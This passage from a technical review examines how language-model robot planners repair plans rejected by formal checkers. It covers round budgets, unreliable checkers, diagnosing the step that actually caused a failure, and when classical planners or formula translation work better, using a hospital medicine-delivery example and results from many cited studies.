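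Ordinary refinement allowed up to three rounds, and the model received the validator's diagnosis after each failed plan. SafeInferCom also checks draft plans while the model is reasoning. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", the system pauses it and has a temporary copy of the model write out the plan implied so far. Depending on the validator's verdict, the system then returns the plan, sends a correction or lets the model continue. If the same violation appears in three checks in a row, the system prompts the model to reconsider its whole approach.

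| Method | 7B: success (tokens) | 14B: success (tokens) | 32B: success (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 10.4% (2,720) | 54.8% (2,808) | 82.8% (1,955) |
| Up to three rounds of refinement | 13.6% (4,861) | 83.2% (4,014) | 92.6% (2,290) |
| One attempt, stopping at the first valid plan | 13.0% (3,075) | 60.0% (2,943) | 88.6% (1,920) |
| One attempt with all checks during reasoning | 14.2% (3,953) | 78.2% (3,220) | 93.2% (2,337) |
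| Refinement and checks during reasoning | 19.6% (4,463) | 90.8% (3,952) | 98.4% (2,119) |

The tokens are the average number that the model wrote per task. (A conventional planner solved all 500 tasks.)

The 14B model failed 45.2% of tasks at the first attempt, and refinement raised its success rate by 28.4 points, so it repaired about 63% of the first failures. Refinement repaired about 57% of first failures for the 32B model and only 4% for the 7B model. Xu and colleagues did not test fresh attempts, so some of these repairs may have come from the extra tries alone.

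The simple formula overestimates success for all three models in these results. It uses the success rate of one attempt to predict that three rounds will solve 28% of tasks with the 7B model, 91% with the 14B model and over 99% with the 32B model. The tasks varied in difficulty, since the 7B model solved none of the block-stacking tasks at the first attempt but 22% of the lift tasks.

### Valid plans that the model abandons

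Some failures were avoidable because the model had found a valid plan and then replaced it. This happened in 34% of the 32B model's failed single attempts, and in 27 of 32 failures on the lift problem. Returning the first valid plan raised the 32B model's success rate from 82.8% to 88.6% and used slightly fewer tokens.

The models were also poor at correcting their own mistakes. After an unsafe intermediate plan, every model changed an existing action in its next plan less than 37% of the time on average. Otherwise it kept the faulty actions, sometimes adding more after them. With the validator's feedback, the 32B model needed an average of 2.0 further checks to get from an unsafe plan to a safe one, compared with 3.9 without it.

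The extraction of intermediate plans agreed with human readings of the reasoning in 87.5% of 128 cases. An extraction error can trigger a misleading correction, but it can't make an invalid plan pass, because the validator checks the same list of actions that the system returns.

All three models used fewer tokens when refinement was combined with checks during reasoning. The 32B model's average time per task also fell from 151 to 116 seconds. The slowest 5% of tasks still took at least 288 seconds, compared with at least 329 for refinement alone. A robot's time limit has to allow for these slow cases.

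In VirtualHome, the household simulator, the validator also checked constraints throughout the plan. This makes the test more like the hospital delivery.

| Method | 7B: success (tokens) | 14B: success (tokens) | 32B: success (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 3% (1,489) | 20% (1,227) | 34% (1,282) |
| One attempt with checks during reasoning | 8% (7,779) | 59% (4,411) | 52% (3,520) |
| Refinement and checks during reasoning | 16% (20,746) | 69% (7,823) | 61% (7,988) |

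The full method used more than six times as many tokens as one attempt for the two larger models, and about 14 times as many for the smallest. The 14B model overtook the 32B model once it received feedback, so first-attempt scores don't reliably predict scores after several rounds. Xu and colleagues did not test refinement alone in VirtualHome, so it is unclear how much the later rounds contributed.

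### Newer models and robot missions

Stronger models leave fewer failures for the loop to repair. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 hard planning tasks, some requiring more than 1,000 steps. Without any repair, GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Gemini still solved 231 when all meaningful names were replaced with random strings, so unfamiliar names cause less trouble than they did for older models.

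On easier tasks, a repair loop may have almost nothing to fix. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four sets of tasks from PlanBench without extra help, so a repair loop could add at most about three points. The hospital delivery needs only five actions, and a current model that has both rules in its prompt should usually pass the first check. The limit on rounds then matters mainly for unusual requests and for rules that the prompt leaves out.

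Models still differ widely when they can repair their plans. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), language models planned the use of software tools and had one chance to repair an invalid plan. The plan was still invalid in 23% of planning turns with gpt-oss-20b, 19% with Qwen3-32B and 4% with GPT-5 mini.

*Inhabitant* (2026) gives language models control of a simulated human body that walks around furniture and picks things up. After a missed grasp, the next revised try succeeded 47% of the time with Claude Opus 5.5 and 24% with two weaker models, GLM-5.3-Flash and gpt-6-luna. All the models measured the result of most tries, such as where the hand had stopped relative to the object, so the weaker ones had feedback too. The budget ran out in 40 of GLM-5.3-Flash's 42 failed episodes and in 45 of gpt-6-luna's 52, so a larger budget might have allowed some to succeed. These percentages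 may not carry over to a loop with a formal checker, because the feedback here consisted of measurements.

Success also depends on what the loop is allowed to change. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, the success rate with each of the three language models tested was lowest for the version of the method that could not reconsider the plan after a later stage failed.

Few studies of robot missions report how many retries each run used. *As You Wish* allowed ten retries per mission, shared among the models that wrote the mission, wrote the formula and judged example runs. It tested 14 missions five times each, and 63 of the 70 runs succeeded. The system recovered from 10 of the 16 conflicts in which either the judge rejected the formula or the model checker rejected the mission. The model used many retries to fix mismatched brackets in formulas, but it always fixed them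 within the limit. The study doesn't give the number of retries per run, so it's unclear whether three would have worked as well as ten.

Six of the seven failures in *As You Wish* came from two of its 14 missions. Both described the work loosely, for example by asking for a "low" reading instead of one below 30°C. The other 12 missions had one failure in 60 runs between them. More retries may do little for the two difficult missions, but clearer instructions could help a lot.

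*Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (2026) reports 13 simulated runs in which a language model directed a group of robots. None of the runs needed a repair. The language model took an average of 31.6 seconds, including any retries, in the slowest configuration. These were selected runs, so they don't show how often repair would be needed in normal use.

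### When the checker makes mistakes

A loop can also stop because an unreliable checker has accepted a bad plan. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model judged the plans and 96.5% of sequences converged within three rounds. That figure doesn't measure how many of the final plans were valid.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe an unreliable loop with four probabilities:

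- False acceptance, ρ₀: the checker accepts an invalid plan.
- False rejection, ρ₁: the checker rejects a valid plan.
- Repair, α: a revision makes an invalid plan valid.
- Damage, β: a revision makes a valid plan invalid.

Suppose the model revises every plan in every round, whatever the checker reports. Each revision repairs an invalid plan with probability α and breaks a valid one with probability β. If a share Q of the plans is valid before a round, the share afterwards is Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α. The share stops changing when revisions break as many plans as they repair, which means Qβ = (1 − Q)α, or Q = α/(α + β).

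Suppose each round of revision fixes an invalid plan with probability α = 0.4 and breaks a valid one with probability β = 0.1. The share of valid plans then approaches 80%, wherever it starts. If half the plans are valid at the start, revision raises the share to 65%, 72.5% and 76.3% over three rounds. If 90% are valid at the start, revision lowers it to 85%, 82.5% and 81.3%.

Wu, Shen and colleagues use this result to decide when to stop. Their method, VRR-Stop, estimates the probability that the current plan is valid and asks for another revision only if that probability is below α/(α + β). Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of being valid, ρ₀ is 0.2 and ρ₁ is 0.1. If the checker accepts the plan, the probability that it is valid rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. This is above the resting point of 80%, so the loop stops. If the checker rejects the plan, the probability falls to 11% and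 the loop continues.

This rule identifies when another revision is likely to do more harm than good, but it doesn't establish that the plan is safe enough for a robot to carry out. In the example, the loop stops when the plan has an 18% chance of being invalid, which would be unacceptable in a hospital.

The experiments covered mathematics, programming and tool use. On school mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-3B, five rounds of revision raised the share of correct answers from 74.0% to 87.5%. In a stress test, five rounds lowered it from 70.0% to 11.6%, while VRR-Stop finished at 72.2% with an average of 0.72 revisions. The stress test deliberately caused much of this drop by altering numbers or conditions in the copy of the problem that the model used for revisions, such as changing "every 10 minutes" to "every 17 minutes". The result therefore shows what can happen if a repair prompt misstates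 the task, not how much damage revision typically does.

VRR-Stop also needs a checker that can tell valid answers from invalid ones. When Llama-3-8B was the judge, it was nearly as likely to accept invalid answers as valid ones, and the share of correct answers fell from 80.3% to 22.3%. A more cautious method, which kept the earlier answer unless a new one received at least five more of the judge's eight votes, ended with 79.3% correct.

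When a sound checker stops the loop at the first valid plan, the system releases that plan without asking the model to revise it, so revision can't damage a valid plan and β has no effect. Allowing more rounds can then only raise the share of solved tasks or leave it unchanged. If the checker is sound but sometimes rejects a valid plan, the next revision may spoil that plan. The robot may then miss a delivery, but the error can't lead the system to release an invalid plan.

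### Setting the round budget

To decide how many rounds to allow, a designer can run a pilot on tasks like those the robot will receive, in roughly the same proportions. The pilot should use the final model, prompts and checker, and allow many more rounds than the designer is likely to choose. For each task, software records how long each round took and which round produced the first accepted plan.

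The designer can then plot the total share of tasks solved after each round. *STeP* (2026), a system for controlling robot arms, presents 20 trials this way, counting how many succeeded with at most one, two or three calls for a new plan. Suppose that a pilot of 200 hospital deliveries with a limit of ten rounds gives these results:

| Round | Unsolved at the start | Solved in this round | Share of unsolved tasks solved | Total solved |
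|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 150 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 50 | 24 | 48% | 87% |
| 3 | 26 | 10 | 38% | 92% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 25% | 94% |
| 5 | 12 | 2 | 17% | 95% |
| 6 to 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 95% |

The last row covers only ten deliveries, so it doesn't prove that further rounds are useless. The true chance of solving such a delivery in rounds 6 to 10 could be as high as 26%, the upper end of a 95% confidence range. But these deliveries are only 5% of the total, so even at 26%, five more rounds would raise the overall success rate by 1.3 percentage points.

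The time limit also restricts the number of rounds. Suppose the robot has 60 seconds to find a plan, and a slow round, at the 95th percentile, takes 20 seconds. Three slow rounds fit, so the budget is three and the expected success rate is about 92%. With two minutes, six rounds would fit, but the curve gives little reason to go beyond four or five. The designer should time later rounds separately, because their prompts may be longer. Software should also stop the loop when time runs out, even mid-round.

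Raising the limit adds little to the average number of rounds, because only unsolved tasks use the extra ones. In this pilot, the average delivery takes 1.38 rounds with a limit of three and 1.52 with a limit of five. People whose requests eventually fail do most of the extra waiting, since they wait through every round before the robot refuses.

The designer also has to define what counts against the budget. GAVEL counts only calls to the language model, so its software can make several edits between calls. *As You Wish* counts every retry by any of its three models, so a few missing brackets can use up tries that might be needed to correct the mission. *Prefix Executability* (2026), which tests software agents, sets separate limits of five candidate plans and ten actions. If none of the five plans passes, the agent may still act without an approved plan. That is reasonable in a benchmark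 that scores the agent's next actions, but the delivery robot should stay at its dock.

If failures cluster in certain kinds of task, the designer should plot a separate curve for each kind. Plan length is one likely cause, since success in Zhang and colleagues' tests fell as plans grew longer, both with and without feedback. Deliveries to a single ward might need two rounds, while a tour of six wards might still benefit from a fifth round. A new language model, rule or map can change these curves, so the designer should repeat the pilot whenever one is introduced.

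## Whether the model fixes the cause or only the flagged step

A loop can use up its rounds because the model keeps editing the wrong part of the plan. The checker flags step 4 of plan A, "go to ward", because that step breaks rule 1. But the mistake was step 3, "go to laundry", because once the robot is in the laundry with the medicine, it can no longer deliver it.

### One mistake, two broken rules

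Suppose the repair prompt contains only the flagged step and rule 1. The model inserts "sanitise" before "go to ward", which gives plan B.

| Position | Plan B: action | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | dock |
| 1 | go to pharmacy | pharmacy |
| 2 | pick up | pharmacy, carrying |
| 3 | go to laundry | laundry, carrying |
| 4 | sanitise | laundry, carrying, sanitise |
| 5 | go to ward | ward, carrying |
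| 6 | hand over | ward, delivered |

Rule 1 now holds because the robot sanitises before it enters the ward. Rule 2 fails at position 4, so the checker flags "sanitise". If the next message contains only that step and rule 2, the obvious edit is to delete "sanitise", which restores plan A. The loop can alternate between the two plans until the budget runs out. Replacing "go to laundry" with "go to hall" gives plan D, which passes.

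Plan B adds one action to plan A and plan D replaces one, so both are equally close to plan A. Asking for a small change is therefore not always a mistake. *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling* (2026) describes a supervisor that deliberately changes a failed plan as little as possible by substituting or reordering actions, reassigning robots, or correcting details such as locations. These operations can turn plan A into plan D but not into plan B, which needs an extra action.

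The checker's evidence steers the model towards plan B. A checker that stops at the first violation returns one rule and a trace that ends at the flagged step. The easiest way to satisfy that rule is to edit the plan right beside that step, and the message doesn't show that the robot had another option at step 3.

Systems that guard software agents also focus on the flagged step. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, nearly all the enforcement systems it covers either block the offending action, or log it and continue, or abort the task. One, Agent-C, replaces the offending call with a permitted one. None writes a new section of the plan that meets every constraint and still reaches the goal. Replacing only "go to ward" in plan A would leave the robot with the medicine undelivered.

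### What counts as the cause

Hardware engineers faced a similar problem with long counterexamples. *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) treats a trace as a table of truth values, with an entry for each variable at each moment. An entry is critical if switching it undoes the failure, so that the formula either holds or is undecided.

This simple test misses some causes. Suppose a formula requires a, b and c to be true at all times, and all three are false at the start. If only a is switched, the formula still fails because b and c are false. The same holds for b and c, so no entry is critical. Beer and colleagues therefore adapt a broader definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. An entry is a cause if it becomes critical after some other entries are changed, as long as those changes alone don't undo the failure. Here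 a becomes critical once b and c are changed, so a is a cause, and by the same argument so are b and c.

Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, so it may take too long to be practical in the worst case. Beer and colleagues use a fast approximation that never misses a cause but may include a few entries that aren't causes. IBM built it into its verification tool RuleBase PE, which marks the causes of the first failure on the trace with red dots.

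For plan A and rule 1, the definition gives four causes:

- "Laundry" is true at position 3.
- "Sanitise" is false at position 3.
- "Ward" is true at position 4.
- "Sanitise" is false at position 4.

Switching any one of these would undo the violation. The list includes the laundry visit, which the flagged step alone would not reveal. However, two of the four entries point towards plan B. The method uses only the trace and the broken formula, so it ignores rule 2 and the robot's abilities, and would even allow the robot to sanitise in the ward.

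The definition of a repair needs to cover actions and the whole specification. For each step of the failed plan, software can check whether any valid plan begins with the same actions through that step.

| Steps of plan A kept | Does a valid plan begin this way? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| 1 | Yes |
| 1 and 2 | Yes, plan D |
| 1 to 3 | No |
| 1 to 4 | No |

Once the answer is no, it stays no, because keeping more steps can't add options. The cause is the step at which the answer changes from yes to no, here step 3. If the task is feasible and the plan breaks a safety rule, there is exactly one such step, at or before the flagged step. The backward search from successful deliveries, which finds the laundry trap, also gives this answer.

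The same test identifies step 3 as the cause in plan B, even though the checker flags a different step and a different rule. The two plans fail in different ways because of the same mistake. The test also rules out some repairs, because any new plan that keeps every step up to and including the cause must fail. If the answer is still yes after the plan's last step, the plan contains no such mistake and only needs more actions.

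Researchers who study failures of software agents have proposed related definitions. *HPFA* (2026) looks for the earliest step whose replacement could lead to success, with all later steps rewritten. Taken literally, this definition selects step 2 of plan A, "pick up", because the robot could visit the hall first, come back for the medicine and still deliver it. But nothing was wrong with step 2. When later steps can change freely, almost any early step can count as the earliest repairable one.

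*FALAT* (2026) looks for the smallest set of steps whose correction would fix the failure. This suits a plan with several separate mistakes, such as two deliveries that both go through the laundry. The yes-or-no test would find only the first mistake, and the second would appear in the next round.

### A transcript with ten rules

Yang and colleagues published a transcript in which the Safety Chip, their system for blocking unsafe actions, enforces ten rules at once. A robot has to deliver a book to a bookshelf. In the prompt's worked example, the robot fetches the book from a bedside table and puts it on the shelf. The system blocks the model four times.

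| Blocked action | Rule in the error message | What the model does next |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the bedside table | Visit the bookshelf before the bedside table | Visits the bookshelf first |
| Grab the book | Turn on the coffee machine before picking up the book | Walks to the coffee machine, touches it and returns for the book |
| Stop | After shelving the book, visit the television and put the mail on the office table | Fetches and delivers the mail, then visits the television |
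| Stop | After being in the hallway, visit the statue | Visits the statue |

Each change deals with the message the model has just received. Yang and colleagues had not told the model any of the rules beforehand, so it could not have known that picking up a book required a working coffee machine. Its one-at-a-time fixes therefore don't show that it was unable to plan for all ten rules. Better evidence comes from the researchers' separate tests with the rules in the prompt, where GPT-4 did badly once there were more than five.

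The fourth violation was probably avoidable. The published truth values show that the robot passed through the hallway on its first walk to the bedside table, so the statue visit was already due when the model first tried to stop. But the error message, which a language model wrote, included only the television and the mail. A program that listed every unmet obligation would have included the statue and could have saved a round.

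The transcript also can't show whether the model would correct an earlier mistake. The model could fix all four violations by adding actions before or after the blocked one, so it never had to do what plan A requires, which is to undo an action the system had already accepted.

### Signs of a superficial repair

Several patterns in a loop's log suggest that the model is repairing symptoms.

| Pattern | Sign in the log | Delivery example |
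|---|---|---|
| Same violation again | The new plan breaks the rule in the last message | From the laundry, the robot returns to the pharmacy and enters the ward through the hall, still without sanitising |
| New violation | The new plan breaks a rule that the old one met | Plan B after plan A |
| Alternation | The new plan matches one from an earlier round | A, B, A |
| Lost goal | The plan meets every safety rule but not the goal | Plan C: go to pharmacy, pick up, go to laundry |
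| Avoided condition | A rule holds only because its condition never arises | Plan D never enters the laundry |

Plan C is plan A without the flagged step and the handover. It satisfies both rules, so a checker that tested only safety would accept it, and the robot would end up in the laundry with the medicine.

*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* gives an example of a repair that causes a new violation. Two trucks must stay at least a metre apart and arrive within 20 seconds. At one metre per second, their direct routes take about 14 seconds, but the trucks would collide where the routes cross. After feedback about the collision, the model sends one truck on a detour of about 37 metres. This keeps the trucks apart but misses the deadline, which the first plan would have met. After a second message, the model finds two 20-metre routes that meet both requirements. The routes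 share a stretch of road, but the trucks use it at different times.

When a revised plan passes by avoiding a condition, the change can be harmless, or it can skip part of the task. Plan D is harmless because delivering medicine doesn't require a visit to the laundry. But suppose the nurse also asked for clean sheets from the laundry, and the goal formula covers only the medicine. Plan D would still pass, and the patient would get no sheets. To catch this, someone has to compare the accepted plan with the original request, because the formulas leave out the sheets.

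Results from the same study suggest that such omissions occur, but not often. In 128 of 140 runs with GPT-5, the full system produced controls that the machines could carry out. In five of those 128 runs, the result did not do what the user had asked.

### Measuring whether repairs reach the cause

No robot study appears to measure this directly. The nearest figure comes from Xu and colleagues, who counted how often a model changed an existing action after an unsafe plan, but not whether it changed the right one. A designer can calculate three measures from the loop's own logs, provided that the checker tests every rule on every complete plan:

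- Recurrence rate: the share of repairs that again break the rule in the last message.
- Regression rate: the share of repairs that break a rule or miss a goal that the previous plan met.
- Distance from the cause: the number of the first changed step minus the number of the step that caused the failure.

The distance is zero when the repair starts at the step that caused the failure. It is positive when the repair starts later, so the new plan keeps the cause and cannot pass. It is negative when the repair starts earlier, and the earlier change may help or may be unnecessary.

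Suppose the delivery loop produces plans A, B, A and D.

| Repair | Breaks the same rule again? | Breaks a rule that held before? | Distance from the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | No | Yes, rule 2 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| B to A | No | Yes, rule 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| A to D | No | No | 3 − 3 = 0 |

Two of the three repairs failed. The regression rate of two in three captures these failures, but the recurrence rate is zero, so a designer who tracked only recurrence would conclude that the model fixes every problem reported to it. The log should also record which rules the model had seen, because breaking an undisclosed rule is weak evidence about its ability to plan.

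Even a successful repair may be a lucky guess, especially in a building with only two routes. The designer can test for this by continuing the conversation with a different map. Suppose the hall closes and a storeroom now connects the pharmacy to the ward. The model will choose the storeroom if it has inferred why the medicine can't go through the laundry, but it will fail if it has learned only to use the hall. The test needs several maps, because a guess between two routes is right half the time.

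In another test, the original prompt contains both rules, but the repair messages never mention rule 2. If the model uses only the latest message, it will tend to produce plan B. The original prompt needs to include rule 2 because a model that was never told the rule would follow it mostly by luck.

### Evidence from programs and proofs

Repairs to programs can be better evidence of whether a model fixes the cause than repairs to single plans, because a program has to work on many tasks and a patch for one case will not be enough. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote heuristic functions for ten kinds of planning problem. Each function assigns a number to every state, and the planner keeps moving to a state with a lower number. The functions had to guarantee that the planner would never get stuck before reaching the goal. The validator stopped at the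 first state where the planner would get stuck, but a new function had to pass on all the training tasks. The model needed an average of 3.4 functions per run.

One repair concerned two blocks, each in the way of where the other had to go. The first function ignored this obstruction while the robot's arm was empty but counted it once the arm held a block. The starting state scored 4 and both possible moves led to a score of 5, so the planner was stuck. The final function looked for cycles of blocks that obstruct each other and counted the extra work from the beginning, whereas a superficial patch would have changed only the score of that one state. With the final function, the starting state scored 6 and both moves led to 5.

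For satellites that take photographs, the first function estimated the work for each image separately and left out the recalibration that switching instruments can require. The final, repaired function accounted for order by counting the remaining work as a sequence of actions for each satellite.

The functions also worked on new tasks, most of them much larger. In 2,700 test runs, the planner got stuck only once. It ran out of time in about 30% of runs, and some of those might have got stuck later. Still, the result shows that a model can repair an underlying fault even when the checker returns one counterexample at a time. Arya and colleagues' rule lists passed on most unseen maps, which supports the same conclusion.

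Proof repair gives a more direct measure of superficial fixes. In *EXVERUS*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 187 faulty proofs for Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs written in Rust. Each proof needed a change to just one loop invariant. In one condition, the model received a single counterexample and proposed several repairs.

Of the 243 proposed repairs that eliminated the counterexample, 172 passed the full check and the other 71, or 29%, failed it. This is the closest available estimate of how often a model fixes a counterexample without fixing its cause, though it may not apply to robot plans. The counterexamples were also less reliable than a model checker's, because a language model wrote the queries that produced them. Of the 153 repairs that did not eliminate the counterexample, 38 still passed the full check.

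The system repaired 106 of the 187 proofs when given ten counterexamples and 100 when given one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Testing the remedies

An obvious remedy is to report every violation at once. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026) describes a factory planner whose checker returns all the safety violations in a plan, with a trace showing, for example, a machine that starts before another has moved. The study leaves open whether the loop reliably converges. A complete list would have helped in the Safety Chip transcript, where one message omitted the statue. It would not help with plan A, which breaks only rule 1. Rule 2 becomes a problem only after the model inserts "sanitise".

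The checker must also test every rule in every round, including the goal. If it retested only rule 1 after the first repair, it would accept plan B and the robot could spoil the medicine. Full retesting keeps the robot from carrying out plan B, but the loop can still alternate between faulty plans. Including both rules in every message may keep the model from proposing plan B.

For plan A, the most useful addition is the location of the cause:

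> You can keep steps 1 and 2. No acceptable plan begins with steps 1 to 3.

The same two sentences apply to plan B, so the model receives consistent advice in both rounds. For plan A, a designer could skip the search and use the monitor for the broken rule, because the monitor for rule 1 moves from Clear to Pending at step 3. This would point to the wrong step for plan B, because the monitor for rule 2 has no such intermediate state and changes only when the robot sanitises.

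In *LOGIV*, Lu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to choose the right steps to change. Their system repairs plans for two-armed robots when a condition that later actions need stops being true, such as when a bridge support moves before the beam is in place. It traces which actions depend on that condition, and then a classical planner, not a language model, writes the repair.

In one test, Lu and colleagues replaced this tracing with a rule that chose steps by their position in the plan. Both versions changed about a quarter of the remaining plan on average, but success fell from 72% to 61% in ordinary runs, and from 60% to 52% when something disturbed the robot. This suggests that the choice of steps to change can matter as much as the number of steps changed. But with 100 runs per setting, chance could explain much of either gap.

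A designer can also ask the model for a diagnosis before it writes a new plan. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) provides a useful pattern, with instructions that tell a model to prefer the step that introduced a mistake over later steps that only repeat or amplify it. They also favour the first step at which the agent had enough information to do better. If the prompt for plan A omitted the rules, the agent didn't have that information at any step, and the designer should first correct the prompt.

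*FALAT* warns that language models often mistake a later consequence for the decisive error. *DeFA* (2026) therefore has a model assess, for each suspect step, whether a correct alternative was available and would have turned failure into success. For the delivery robot, software can compute this with a search. If the model blames step 4, the system can report that the plan was already beyond repair after step 3, before the model writes a new plan based on the wrong diagnosis.

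The best evidence that diagnosis helps comes from Sun, Yang and Pei (2026), in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*. They trained two versions of a model to repair Verus proofs. One reasoned in ordinary prose, and the other first wrote down a concrete state in which the proof failed. On 471 problems, the first version solved 39.3% and the second 50.5%. But on 53 problems from real systems software, the first solved 15.1% and the second only 9.4%.

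Sun and colleagues also found that a counterexample can mislead if it concerns a later fact while an earlier one is still missing. In a binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list, the proof must first establish that the search stays within the list. The model's counterexample used a position outside the relevant range when those limits were missing, but identified the faulty comparison once they were in place.

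Success rose to 61.6% after further training that rewarded the model for establishing such prerequisites first, compared with 53.7% when the reward depended mainly on passing the check. But the new reward also increased with the number of correct invariants in the proof, so rewarding the order may not explain the whole gain.

If these measures fail, the system can discard the plan and ask for a completely new one. A repeated plan, or a cause that remains after two repairs, is a better trigger for this than a repeated violation. SafeInferCom prompts its model to reconsider after the same violation occurs three times in a row, which would never happen while the model alternates between plans A and B, because they break different rules. Lu and colleagues' system stops a repair as soon as its planner returns a candidate it has already tried.

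Replanning everything has more drawbacks once the robot is moving. When Lu and colleagues' system replanned all the remaining actions after a disturbance, it succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 60% for local repair. The robot also repeated an average of 1.6 actions whose results were still valid, compared with 0.2 for local repair. The delivery robot is still at its dock when its plans fail the check, so replanning everything takes only the time to write and check another plan.

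The new prompt should leave out plans A and B, because the model might copy them, but it can include the constraint the search found: "Do not enter the laundry while carrying the medicine." This constraint follows from the two rules, the map and the robot's four actions, so it excludes no valid plan. Software can add it to the prompt for every later delivery, but must derive it again if the map, rules or actions change.

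## When a planner or a filter should replace re-prompting

The search that shows why the robot must not enter the laundry with the medicine can also find a valid plan without using a language model. It starts at the dock and tries every action that breaks no rule. It tracks only which of the five places the robot is in, whether the robot is carrying medicine, whether it has delivered any, and whether the monitor for rule 1 is in Clear or Pending, so there are at most 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 combinations. If the search tries shorter plans first, the first plan it finds that delivers medicine is plan D, the route through the hall.

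A serious objection to repair loops is that a world model complete enough to check a plan is often complete enough to compute one. A designer who has described every action's preconditions and effects for the checker can give the same description to a classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions from the starting state to the goal. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the classical planner Fast Downward solved every task, while the best language-model loop solved 98.4% and took almost two minutes per task on a data-centre graphics processor. According to Corrêa and colleagues, classical planners typically solve tasks within seconds on a single processor core. A planner that searches exhaustively can also prove that no plan exists.

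### When a planner is not enough

Some environments come with a checker but no planner. In VirtualHome, for example, Xu and colleagues could build a validator on top of the simulation but had no ready-made planner. A simulator that can report the result of a single action weakens this reason for re-prompting, because it is enough to run a simple search like the one above. The search becomes impractical if each simulated step is slow or the robot has many possible actions. With 300 possible actions at every step, there are 27 million plans of three actions. A language model skips nearly all of them because it rarely proposes implausible actions, such as looking for coffee in the bath. The case for re-prompting is strongest when the checker accepts only finished plans and the designer can't inspect how it works.

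Search can also take too much computation when the action model is complete. Each extra ordering rule can double the number of combinations, because its monitor can be in one of two states, Clear or Pending. With ten rules like rule 1, the delivery robot's 40 combinations become at most 20,480, which a computer can still search easily. With thirty, the maximum is about 21 billion. A good planner explores only a small part of these by estimating which states are closer to the goal, but some tasks are still too large.

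On Corrêa and colleagues' 360 hard tasks, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each, the best classical planner solved 234 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Gemini did better where plans repeat the same pattern, such as preparing children's snacks (44 of 45 tasks, against 23 for the planner). It did worse at controlling planetary rovers (16 against 31) and lifts (36 against 45). Using the better of the two in each of the eight domains would have solved 279 tasks. For tasks of this size, it makes sense to run both and check both results. Some of these tasks involve hundreds of blocks, which makes them much larger than a five-action delivery.

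The third reason to keep the language model is that it can use preferences that nobody has formalised. A nurse may ask the robot to avoid the corridor where patients are sleeping. If no proposition describes sleeping patients, a planner can't take the request into account. A language model can, although the checker can't confirm that it did. This is a good reason to involve a language model, but not necessarily to have it write the plan, since it could instead choose among several valid plans produced by the planner.

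Designers can also formalise some preferences from data. *EvoPlan* (2026) derives a constraint from recorded demonstrations, including some in which people steer robots by remote control, and writes it in signal temporal logic (STL), which extends temporal logic with measured quantities and time limits. This works for preferences that recur in the recordings, but not for a request that a nurse makes once. *EvoPlan* still uses a language model instead of classical search to propose and repair its plans.

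### Translating the instruction for a solver

If only the wording of the task is informal, the language model can translate it into a formula and leave the planning to a solver. Re-prompting then corrects the translation instead of the plan. Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *AutoTAMP*, built a system of this kind for robots that move around a flat map. It works in four steps:

1. The language model translates the instruction into STL.
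2. A conventional program checks the formula's syntax and returns any errors to the model, up to five times.
3. A solver computes a timed route that satisfies the formula and stays within the robot's top speed.
4. The language model compares the places and times on the route with the original instruction. If they don't match, it changes the formula and the process repeats, up to three times.

Chen and colleagues compared this with having the language model plan the steps itself. Two of their tests took place in a house, with and without a strict time limit. In a third, the robot had to collect the right key for each door. The success rates with GPT-4 were:

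| Method | House, no strict limit | House, strict limit | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model plans, with feedback on infeasible steps | 92.0% | 49.0% | 0.0% |
| Model translates, no corrections | 43.5% | 42.0% | 42.7% |
| Model translates, syntax corrected | 59.5% | 59.0% | 70.0% |
| Full AutoTAMP | 82.5% | 82.0% | 87.7% |

In the house without a strict limit, the robot could travel directly between any two places, so the solver had no hard problem to solve and translation mainly introduced mistakes. The solver became worthwhile once timing or the order of keys and doors mattered. Correcting the formula roughly doubled the success rate in all three tests.

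AutoTAMP needs to know the position and shape of every room and obstacle in advance. It can also be slow, and Chen and colleagues counted any case that took more than 90 minutes as a failure. The last step relies on a language model's judgement, so the solver may produce a route that satisfies the wrong formula.

Translation may also help newer models less. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024), GPT-4o solved 60 of 100 block-stacking tasks when it translated them for a planner and 33 when it planned directly. The reasoning model o3-mini was an exception because it already planned well by itself. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) found that translation does not always bring the easier checking and better scaling its supporters expect. A designer with a strong model should test both approaches.

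### Correcting the formula with counterexamples

A translated task can allow behaviour that the safety rules forbid. Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, look for such conflicts before planning begins. Their system, AutoSafeLTL, uses a language-inclusion check to test whether every trace that satisfies the task formula also satisfies the safety rule. Software turns both formulas into automata and searches for a trace that the task automaton accepts and the safety automaton rejects. One language model explains this counterexample and suggests a correction, and another rewrites the task formula. The loop stops after 25 iterations.

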